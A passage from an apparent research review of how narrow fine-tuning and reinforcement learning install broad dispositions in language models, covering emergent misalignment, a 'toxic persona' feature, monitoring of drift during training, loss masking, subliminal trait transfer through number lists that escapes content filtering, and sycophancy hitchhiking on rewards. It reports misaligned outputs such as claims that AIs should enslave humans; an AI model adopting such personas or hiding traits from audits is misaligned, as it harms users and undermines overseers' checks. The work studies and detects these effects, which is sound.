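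The researchers also gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With the readings and five questions to the models, it identified the broad subject or aim in 91% of cases. It did so in 82% of cases with the readings and no questions. An agent without the readings succeeded in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

The readings reveal the subject of a model's training data better than they reveal its disposition. A developer who learns that a model was trained on a lot of text about investing still doesn't know whether it will mislead people about their savings. From the readings alone, the agent reliably noticed misaligned training data or odd behaviour in three of the six models trained on harmful advice.

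The trace persisted beyond the opening tokens. The researchers looked as far as the 128th position and found that later positions usually carried less information but still revealed the subject. This resembles a constant bias in the model's state, as the shared-state account predicts.

The models seem to depend on this bias. In three models that had learned false facts, the researchers replaced the part of each activation that lay along the difference with its value in the original model, at every position. All three then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, and two predicted ordinary web text better. The researchers interpret the bias as overfitting, in which a model fine-tuned on only one subject learns to predict that subject everywhere.

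That explanation also implies a limit to the method. Adding unrelated text equal to a tenth of the fine-tuning data substantially weakened the traces, and ordinary chat training left few or none. Training a commercial assistant on varied data could therefore make it sycophantic without leaving such traces.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the disposition itself in the model's activations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They compared the models before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the activation at each token as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case 64 out of 2.1 million.

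Wang and colleagues averaged each feature's activity over the tokens of test conversations and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each one, at every token, and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. In pretraining text, the feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its increase after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

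Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining, because such a character would plausibly give the bad answers in the training data. The model then behaves like that character on other subjects too. Their account is close to the one in *The Persona Selection Model*, and they have direct evidence that the feature can influence behaviour.

The toxic persona feature does not fully explain emergent misalignment. Several of the ten features were related to sarcasm. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtle errors. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature increased factual errors. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data also gave misaligned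 answers with little activity in the toxic persona feature, although many of those answers were barely coherent.

It is also unclear how evenly the change is spread across tokens. Many of the ten features represent properties of long passages and are often most active on tokens that do not look malicious, which suggests that the change is diffuse. But the reported increases are averages, and an average increase of 0.1 over 200 tokens could mean an increase of 0.1 at every token or an increase of 2 at ten of them. The drift that Lu and colleagues measured along the Assistant Axis is ambiguous in the same way. Plotting the change at each token would show how it is distributed.

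### Does the internal change come first?

"Before" could mean earlier in a response or earlier in training. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful and harmless data. Every ten training steps, they recorded the model's activations at the last token of 115 neutral prompts, before it had written anything. They projected the change in activations from the original model onto seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.

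A single combination of these directions, mainly less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking, explained 78.6% of the variation between training runs. Nghiem and colleagues also trained a predictor for each model to estimate, from the seven measurements, how often the model would give misaligned answers. They labelled a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On datasets they had not seen, the predictors missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251.

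So the internal state at the end of a harmless prompt contains a lot of information about how the model will answer other questions. A predictor based on a single trait direction, Chen and colleagues' "evil" persona vector, was less reliable. It missed only 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but gave false alarms on 25.5% of the safe ones.

The internal change gave little advance warning during training. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the misaligned behaviour in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. But this is a weak test of which change comes first, because Nghiem and colleagues trained the predictors to estimate how misaligned a model already was. A perfect predictor would therefore raise the alarm exactly when the behaviour crossed the threshold. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, which slightly suggests that some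 of the internal change happens earlier.

The timing also depends on the training method. Those results came from LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the internal drift reached its full size within ten steps. The internal change apparently did come early in that case, but its size no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

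The toxic persona feature responded to a smaller share of bad training data than misalignment scores did. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the feature's activity rose substantially, but misalignment scores were still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of health advice or 75% of code was bad. These figures compare separate models trained on different mixtures, so they don't show that the feature changes earlier within one training run.

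We would expect this gap even if the same internal state controlled behaviour throughout, because an internal measurement can detect a small rise in an unlikely word's score long before the word appears in a limited sample of answers.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tracks a gradual change of this kind. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait writes apparently meaningless number sequences, and a "student" trained on them acquires the trait. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the student's activations shifted more and more in the direction associated with the teacher's trait. When the teacher was not prompted to have the trait, the similarity between the student's shift and that direction stayed at about 0.1. The student could not have learned the trait by copying words that expressed it, because the training text contained none.

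### Do separately trained models change in the same places?

If fine-tuning strengthens something already in the original model, fine-tuning on harmful data about different subjects should affect some of the same components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) tested this with three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

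For each version, they found a misalignment direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model as it read a prompt, and measured how far each copy moved the state at the last prompt token along that direction. Three of the 368 heads were in the top five for all three versions. Three random sets of five heads would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

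To test whether the heads influence behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir let each fine-tuned model write answers with its top five heads reset to the original model's output:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After resetting the top five heads | After resetting random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

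The answers did not become less coherent. Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. On average, this reproduced 59–119% of the heads' effect on the model's preference for given harmful answers, so the heads are partly interchangeable.

Together, these results are good evidence that the models share some machinery, but the heads are not a complete circuit, since between 11% and 23% of answers were still misaligned after the reset. The generation test also used only nine prompts. All three versions started from the same weights, and some heads in that starting model might respond strongly to almost any fine-tuning. Resetting the medical model's five heads had almost no effect on a harmlessly fine-tuned model, but ranking that model's own heads would be a better check of this.

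*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also finds that a sparse set of individual weights contributes to emergent misalignment, and that these weights overlap substantially between training subjects.

### A readable change may not be the trait

A model's activations can shift along a trait direction for reasons unrelated to the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 models fine-tuned from the same base model to have different traits, measuring each model's average shift in activation on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine similarity, largely because every model had moved along a common "fine-tuned" axis. Movement along this axis made up about half the length of each shift, which would alone give two otherwise unrelated shifts a cosine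 similarity of about 0.27.

The study found no pair of opposite traits for which training pushed activations in opposite directions. Of six groups of traits that went together in the models' behaviour, only empathy also appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. The measurements came from one layer of one base model, so other layers might separate the traits better. The results still show that a positive reading on a trait direction needs a comparison with a model fine-tuned for something else.

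Nghiem and colleagues paired dangerous advice about extreme sports with safe answers to the same questions and fine-tuned each model on one set or the other. The Llama and Qwen models trained on safe answers drifted 72% and 65% as far as those trained on dangerous advice. Yet no model trained on safe answers gave misaligned answers more than 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4–26.4% for those trained on dangerous advice. The full set of seven measurements still distinguished the two kinds of training well. Replacing the safety-related directions with seven others, such as humour, warmth and formality, made the predictors miss 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints in the main tests instead of 1.8%. The safety-related directions therefore contain information about misalignment, but the overall amount of drift is a poor measure of it.

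A model can also represent something accurately without acting on it. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, a probe detected harm deep in an answer that the model kept writing. The interventions on the toxic persona feature and the attention heads are stronger evidence than any measurement of activations alone, because changing them changed the behaviour. But weakening a feature at every token shows only that the behaviour is sensitive to it. Fine-tuning may have produced the behaviour mainly by some means other than strengthening that feature. Resetting only the part that fine-tuning changed, as the study of narrow fine-tuning did for false facts, tests this more directly.

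### Steering at only some positions

A vector added at every position can affect the text at only some of them. Sinii and colleagues found that their last-layer vector mostly changed the first token of the response. When they trained a vector for the layer before it, the effects appeared in more places, including words such as "calculations" and the symbols that begin a comment in code. How widely a vector affects the text therefore depends partly on the layer where it is added.

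Steering at only some positions is a more direct test. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) randomized whether to steer Llama 3.1 8B at each token. Steering half the tokens achieved more than 95% of the reduction in toxic language that steering every token did. If each response depended on steering one particular token, steering a random half would miss that token half the time and lose about half the effect.

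The results for inducing fear and sadness are less clear. Llama needed steering at 70% of tokens to reach 75% of the full effect, so the effect was roughly proportional to the share of tokens steered. A single decisive token would produce that pattern on average, but so would many tokens that each contribute a little.

The same paper reports that steering random tokens worked better than steering an opening window, but the comparison does not show that early tokens matter less. When inducing fear in Llama, steering a random half of the tokens had about twice the effect of steering a 32-token window in half of the texts. The other half of the texts in the window condition received no steering, so we would expect a twofold difference even if steering the window worked just as well in the texts that received it.

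Steering deliberately chosen tokens works better than steering random ones. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, steered the tokens whose activations were furthest from the desired behaviour. One version also accounted for how far the recent text had drifted. With the smallest numbers of steered tokens, these methods had two to three times the effect of random steering. Steering about half the tokens achieved 89–92% of the full effect on fear and sadness. Half is far more than a few tokens, but toxicity and emotion are matters of tone that can appear in any sentence. A yes-or-no choice might require steering fewer tokens.

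These fractions are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, steering one token also changes the keys and values that later tokens attend to, so it affects positions that are not steered themselves. Second, stronger steering can compensate for steering fewer positions. *A Coin Flip Per Token* found that the best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used strengths of up to 50 or 80, depending on the model, when steering only the last prompt token, but no more than 5 when steering all prompt tokens.

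In principle, changing the activation at one position can be enough to change a later prediction. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that, for a given internal state at a later step, shifting the activation of a single earlier token can have the same effect on attention as adding text to the prompt. The match becomes approximate when the later state changes, and shifting more tokens by the same amount doesn't necessarily make it hold more widely. The proof covers shifts that an experimenter could choose, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

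The best evidence that training acts at particular positions comes from mathematics. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) let a base model write a solution and steered it only where its next-token prediction disagreed with that of a trained reasoning model. There they added one of 5 to 15 vectors, each for a reasoning step such as checking a result. For four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, steering roughly 5–12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gain in accuracy. For four trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, steering more tokens recovered only 11%.

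Steering at random positions instead cut the recovery from about 77% to −8% for a small model and 28% for a large one. Positions therefore matter, although Venhoff and colleagues had optimised the vectors for positions where the models disagreed, so they would work less well elsewhere anyway. Like token swapping, the method needs the trained model throughout.

For dispositions, the nearest equivalent is still Loos and Eberle's experiment, which pointed to the formatting tokens just before the reply. Nghiem and colleagues took all their measurements at one of these tokens. Their results show that a disposition can be read before the answer begins. But the trained change may be strongest at that token, and the results do not show how strong the change is in the middle of a reply.

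## Which training tokens teach a broad disposition in supervised fine-tuning?

Loss masking is the most direct way to find out which training tokens teach a model a disposition. An experimenter fine-tunes copies of one model on identical text and gives each response token a weight $w_i$ of 1 or 0 in the loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If a disposition disappears when certain tokens have a loss weight of 0, the loss on those tokens was necessary to teach it. If it appears even when only those tokens have a weight of 1, the loss on them is sufficient. A disposition is local in training signal only if a few tokens pass the second test. Researchers run that test less often than the first.

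### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known case of narrow data with broad effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and no explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

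The same code had no such effect when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its replies. What a token teaches therefore depends on its context, so no list of harmful words could fully explain the effect.

Emergent misalignment is also only partly general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. It also spreads unevenly. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three subjects with four kinds of request and found that misalignment spread more readily to other requests of the same kind than to other requests on the same subject.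 When tested on tutoring in any subject, models that had learned to tutor badly were much more misaligned than models that had learned to write bad critiques.

### Scoring and masking tokens

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for the responsible tokens in 6,849 medical questions with fluent but incorrect answers. The answers contain 409,330 tokens, or about 60 each. The method has four steps:

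1. Take a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that other researchers had already fine-tuned on this kind of data, and separate its original weights $\theta_0$ from the update $\Delta\theta$.
2. Run the model with and without the update on every answer, and score each token by how much the update raises its log-probability:

$$s_i=\log\pi_{\theta_0+\Delta\theta}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})-\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

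3. Fine-tune a fresh 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same answers, with the loss masked on the 40% of tokens that scored highest. For comparison, fine-tune one copy with no mask and another with a random 40% masked.
4. Ask each model eight non-medical questions 100 times each, and have GPT-4o judge the answers. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

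The scores were concentrated in a few tokens. The top 5%, about three per answer, held 32% of the total positive score, and the top 10% held 51%. But a high score does not show that the model learned anything from that token's own loss. All positions share parameters, so training on other tokens could have raised the token's probability, which is why the masking step is essential.

Masud and Parvez repeated the procedure with two Qwen models. They scored tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of answers that were misaligned.

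| Training of the small model | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Full loss | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top-scored 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Masking the top-scored tokens cut the number of misaligned answers from 69 to 3 out of 800 in Llama, and from 36 to 1 in Qwen. Each condition is a single training run, and with only eight questions, the 95% interval for the fully trained Llama model's rate of misaligned answers runs from 3.0% to 14.9%. Even so, the drop is large in both model families.

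### How much does the mask show?

The 40% mask covers about 24 tokens per answer, which is more than a few. If the scores beyond the top 10% fall off as smoothly as the published figures suggest, the masked tokens accounted for more than 90% of the total score. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the top 5% are responsible. Masud and Parvez describe 40% as a deliberately strong choice and leave smaller masks for later work. They also did not train on the top-scored tokens alone, which would test whether those tokens are enough.

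The random mask is an imperfect control because it removes far less of the training signal than masking the same number of high-scoring tokens. High-scoring tokens tend to be those to which the original model assigned low probability (the correlation is 0.68), and these produce the largest prediction errors. The small model trained with them masked may therefore have learned less of everything. Its average alignment and coherence scores, 93.5 and 87.4, were close to the untrained model's 95.2 and 87.9, as we would expect if training had barely changed it.

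Masud and Parvez measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on flawed medical answers held out of training. Compared with masking random tokens, masking the top-scored tokens raised perplexity 3.7-fold on words that express certainty but only 1.3-fold on medical vocabulary. The model trained with the top-scored tokens masked therefore predicted medical words nearly as well as the one trained with random tokens masked. But it may already have predicted them well before fine-tuning, and they do not report its perplexity at that stage. They also did not test whether it still gave bad medical advice. If it did not, the mask removed the narrow behaviour along with the broad one, which would be a less interesting result.

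A fairer control would mask random tokens with the same total loss, but even that would be weak evidence about how many tokens matter within an answer. If one particular word per answer taught the misalignment, a random 40% mask would still leave that word in the loss in about 4,100 of the 6,849 answers, which might be enough to learn from. Random masking did not reduce misalignment, which shows that many examples teach the same lesson, but the signal in each example could be concentrated in a few tokens or spread across many.

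### Confident wording or false claims?

The highest-scoring tokens in Llama included words of assurance such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", words that play down a problem such as "minimal" and "unnecessary", and generalisations such as "usually". These words made up 5.3% of the text but accounted for 12.9% of the score in the top 1% of tokens. Few of the highest-scoring tokens were medical terms, which made up 2.9% of the text and accounted for 0.44% of that score. Masud and Parvez suggest that emergent misalignment may depend more on how confidently the answers express flawed content than on the content itself.

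Masud and Parvez's word list does not separate confidence from content very well. It includes "unnecessary", which is the false claim in a sentence telling a patient that a second dose is unnecessary. It also includes "safe", "skip", "avoid", "no" and "not", any of which can be the word that makes advice wrong. The pattern also largely disappeared in Qwen once they compared words of similar rarity, although it held up in Llama. Rewriting the same wrong advice in a hesitant tone and training on it would separate confidence from content better than counting words.

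### Traits that pass through number lists

Unlike bad medical advice, the number lists that transmit traits in subliminal learning have no harmful content that a reader can recognise. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not purely numerical and used the rest to fine-tune a student that had the same base model but not the instruction. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards.

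Number lists also transmitted misalignment. The teacher was GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time. The rate was about 8% for students trained on the teacher's correct and apparently harmless solutions to maths problems, compared with less than 1% for students trained on solutions from well-behaved teachers. In a separate test, putting a teacher's number lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them did not transmit an animal preference, so the model was evidently not picking up the preference just by reading the numbers.

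The effect mostly disappears when teacher and student start from different base models, and Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that suggests why. A simple version needs only a few lines. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change $\Delta$, and let $J$ be the table of how each parameter affects each score on some text. The teacher's scores then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by a positive multiple of $J^\top J\Delta$. The inner product of this movement with the teacher's own change is

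$$\langle\Delta,\;J^\top J\Delta\rangle=\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

So imitating the teacher on any text, however irrelevant, moves the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at a right angle to it. If the two models start from different weights, their tables differ and the guarantee fails. The theorem does not establish how far the student moves. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning with the kernel that describes how an update at one position affects others.

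How much of the trait a student acquires depends heavily on the training set-up. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all its weights freely. A student trained on the same lists, but with only a rank-one change allowed to each weight matrix, named the cat 87% of the time. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting the update favours simple solutions, and that a general preference is a simpler way to fit the lists than thousands of separate adjustments. Any claim that certain tokens teach a trait is therefore incomplete without a description of how the model is trained on them.

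### Where the teachers disagree

Most tokens in a number list would be the same whatever animal the teacher preferred. Suppose one teacher prefers cats, another prefers owls, and both have written "654, 8". If the first would most likely write 2 next and the second 7, that position holds a divergence token. Divergence tokens are rare, and they are the natural candidates for carrying the trait because they are where another teacher would have produced different data.

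Schrodi and colleagues tested this idea with loss masks. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), masking the divergence tokens weakened the transfer, and training on those tokens alone preserved it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) says the masking removed most of the transfer. The result from training on divergence tokens alone is the best evidence so far that the loss at a small share of positions can be enough to teach a trait, and *TAME* has no equivalent test.

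A competing explanation is token entanglement, in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of particular numbers, such as 087, and vice versa. This may contribute, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* cites a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that students still acquired the trait after the entangled tokens were removed from the training data.

The 2026 study *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* applied the same mask to a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference passed from teacher to student in seven of eight models, with shifts ranging from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its size, too small to distinguish from noise. This extends the result beyond animals. The letter preference is broad in that it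 appears across many questions, but it affects only one token of an answer and is much simpler than sycophancy.

Masking tokens by their meaning may not stop a model from learning a trait. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) removed a trait's own token from the loss, and students in two model families still acquired the trait through the other tokens. Tokens with output vectors similar to the trait token's tended to carry the trait, while random tokens of similar frequency did not. A model might therefore still learn to flatter if a developer masked every compliment in a set of sycophantic replies. Similarly, De la Fuente and Conmy's model boxed its answers despite being trained without any loss on the boxes.

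Divergence tokens avoid this problem because experimenters find them by comparing teachers, regardless of what the tokens mean. But this requires access to the teachers and knowledge of which traits they might have, so someone with only the number lists cannot identify the tokens. The comparison can also miss signals, since the same token can be most likely under two teachers but have different probabilities.

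### Five tokens out of forty

Liu and colleagues measured how concentrated the signal is. For each token in a list, they compared its log-probability when the model has the trait instruction $s$ with the average under $K$ neutral instructions $s_k$:

$$g_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid s,x,y_{<t})-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\pi(y_t\mid s_k,x,y_{<t})$$

The sum of $g_t$ over the list is its preference gap. A positive gap means the list is more typical of a teacher with the trait. For lists written under the instruction $s$, the average gap cannot be negative, because it equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's behaviour with and without the trait.

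In about 7,400 lists from a malicious teacher, the five tokens with the largest absolute values of $g_t$ made up 71% of the total on average. In about 7,300 lists from an owl-loving teacher, they made up 67%. The lists were roughly 40 tokens long, so any five tokens would make up 12.5% if the values were all equal. Part of the concentration comes from picking the largest values after measuring them. The largest five of 40 random numbers would make up about 37% of the total if the numbers followed an exponential distribution, but the measured shares are well above that.

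The percentages are based on absolute values, but tokens with positive and negative $g_t$ partly cancel in the actual gap. Although the signal is concentrated in a few tokens per example, the five tokens differ from list to list, so a student that trains on 10,000 lists learns from about 50,000 such positions.

### A weak signal that adds up

Liu and colleagues then asked whether lists with larger gaps push the student further towards the trait. They measured this with a drift score, based on the log-probabilities the student gives to fixed answers that either express the trait or do not. They took a single training step on each of 1,000 lists and correlated each list's gap with the resulting drift. Then they sorted the lists into ten groups by gap, trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, and correlated the groups' average gaps with the students' drift.

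| Model and trait | Correlation after one step, single lists | Correlation after 200 steps, ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, malicious responses | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Qwen, owl preference | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Llama, malicious responses | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Llama, owl preference | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Liu and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that each list pushes the model weakly and noisily towards the trait, and that these pushes add up over training while the noise does not. That is plausible, but the table doesn't show it, because one column compares individual lists and the other compares group averages. Each group contained about 700 lists. If the noise is independent between lists, averaging 700 of them raises a correlation of 0.05 to about 0.8, and a correlation of 0.27 to nearly 1, without any training beyond the first step. The correlations after 200 steps are similar or lower.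 They are also imprecise because there are only ten groups. A correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.34 to 0.95.

The behaviour of the trained students is more convincing. Liu and colleagues also sorted lists into six groups of 10,000 and trained a Qwen student on each. For owls, the students trained on the two groups with the largest gaps mentioned the animal in about 16% of their answers to questions about preferences, while the other four did so in less than 1%. For malicious responses, the rates were 36% and 41% in the top two groups and zero in the bottom one. In Llama, the pattern was weaker for owls, and the groups differed little for malicious responses. Each group had only one student, but the differences in Qwen are too large to dismiss easily.

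They also penalized the student whenever its drift score left a narrow band around its starting value. In Qwen, this reduced malicious responses from 29.5% to 6.4% without making the student less accurate at continuing the number lists. The student can therefore learn the lists without acquiring most of the trait, even though training on the same loss produces both.

### From number lists to unrelated answers

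The trained tokens in these experiments are digits and commas, but the effects appear in ordinary language. Feng and colleagues found that students also mentioned the teacher's favourite animal when asked for something unrelated, such as a short story. Many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, so that question alone would not have revealed the preference.

The student can even learn something broader than the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a teacher that favoured emerald could raise its student's log-probability for "green" more than for "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental condition, some other trait, often a closely related one, gained more than the teacher's own. The student apparently learns a general tendency first and the specific preference later, if at all.

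*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes this breadth to a single vector. The teacher's instruction acts much like adding that vector to its activations at the assistant header, just before its reply, and training gives the student a similar vector. Resetting the student's activations along its vector to their original values removed more than half of the trait, and removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding the student's vector to the original model at every token made that model show the trait more often without any fine-tuning. Schrodi and colleagues' masking results fit this explanation if a student with the same starting weights as the teacher can learn its vector from the few positions where teachers disagree. The vector would then affect the student's answers to unrelated questions.

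Subliminal learning is the clearest case of training signal at a few tokens producing a broad trait. It also suggests how both accounts in the first section could be true, since training at a few positions may install a shared internal state.

The teacher and the training text also seem to have different effects. Askin and colleagues used the same misaligned teacher throughout and varied the text on which it supervised the student. The text affected how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined which kinds of request brought it out most. The student acquired the misalignment even when it wrote all the text itself and the teacher only supplied the probability of each token.

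Models may not learn sycophancy or dishonesty in the same way during ordinary fine-tuning. The theorem does not apply when people, or models with different starting weights, write the training examples, because the student then has no teacher whose weights it can move toward. The examples would have to teach the disposition through their content, as the bad medical advice does. For that kind of data, the strongest evidence comes from an experiment that masked 40% of the tokens.

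## How do dispositions spread when whole responses are rewarded?

In reinforcement learning, the whole response usually receives a single reward, so an experimenter has no example tokens to mask. A natural explanation of the result is that a trait becomes more common if the responses that show it receive more reward than average, wherever in the response it appears. Biologists explain how a trait spreads through a population in much the same way, and their equation also applies to language models.

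### The Price equation

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat all the responses a model might write as a population and each training step as a generation. Let $s(x,y)$ be how strongly the response $y$ to prompt $x$ shows the trait, such as 1 if a judge calls it sycophantic and 0 if not. The average of $s$ over the model's responses is $S$, the strength of the disposition. A training step multiplies the probability of each response by

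$$\omega(x,y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

The new model's average of $s$ equals the old model's average of $\omega s$. The old model's average of $\omega$ is 1, because the new probabilities must also add up to one. Subtracting the old average of $s$ therefore leaves a covariance, plus a term for any change in the scores themselves:

$$\Delta S=\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

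This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. The selection term is positive if training made responses with more of the trait more probable. The transmission term accounts for any change in the trait score of the same response after the training step. It is zero when a judge scores the text, because the same reply is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero when researchers measure the trait in the model's activations, because training changes them.

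Suppose a model writes eight responses to a prompt. Four show the trait, and three of those earn a reward of 1. One of the other four also earns 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.5, so a success has an advantage of 0.5 and a failure −0.5. Because the advantages average zero, the covariance of trait and advantage is the sum of the advantages of the four responses with the trait, divided by eight:

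$$\frac{0.5+0.5+0.5-0.5}{8}=0.125$$

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, so its version of the covariance is 0.25.

If training multiplied each response's probability by $1+0.1A$, where $A$ is the undivided advantage, the share of responses with the trait would rise by $0.1\times0.125$, from 50% to 51.25%. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, because responses share parameters and an update from one changes the probabilities of others. The factor $\omega$ includes all these effects, so the Price equation is true for any update, but a developer can't predict from the equation alone what a given reward will do to a trait.

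### Earning a reward or accompanying it

The covariance in the example would be 0.125 whether the trait caused the higher rewards or merely appeared alongside whatever did. Flattery causes higher rewards if raters give higher scores to people-pleasing replies. It merely accompanies them if, say, the model tends to flatter users in the responses where it works carefully, and raters are rewarding the careful work. An experimenter could tell which is true by removing the flattery from finished responses and grading them again, because the scores would fall only if the flattery had raised them.

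Soubki and colleagues use "hitchhiking" to mean the growth or decline of any trait that selection changes even though the reward doesn't explicitly target it. They compare it to Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes. Belyaev bred the foxes only for tameness, starting in 1959, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. The definition covers both kinds of trait, and their experiments include one of each.

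In the first, an artificial model chose among 16 possible responses to each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on a hidden quality, and the researchers built in accompaniment by making the trait more or less common among high-quality responses. Although the trait never affected the reward, it rose over 2,000 GRPO updates when its correlation with quality was positive and fell when the correlation was negative.

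The second experiment trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. Soubki and colleagues measured sycophancy by how much changing a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer. If the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. If they were right 10% or 25% of the time, suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training.

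Agreement probably earned the reward here, although they present this as hitchhiking. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a suggestion that is right half the time is useful to a small model that has to answer with a single letter and no working. Copying the suggestion was a good way to get the reward, even though the reward wasn't defined in terms of agreement.

A similar distinction appears in the behavioural selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In that model, a pattern of thought grows to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes the pattern to be selected. The final result also depends on how likely each pattern was at the start. A trait that earns no reward can still grow through an earlier choice, through shared parameters or by chance.

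#### A shared earlier choice

Suppose half of a model's responses open like a patient teacher. After that opening, 75% of responses are correct and 75% praise the user, independently of each other. After any other opening, both rates are 25%, again independently. Praise and correctness then have a covariance of 0.0625 across all responses, although praise never makes an answer more likely to be correct. If training raises the share of teacher-like openings from 50% to 80%, the share of responses that praise the user rises from 50% to 65%.

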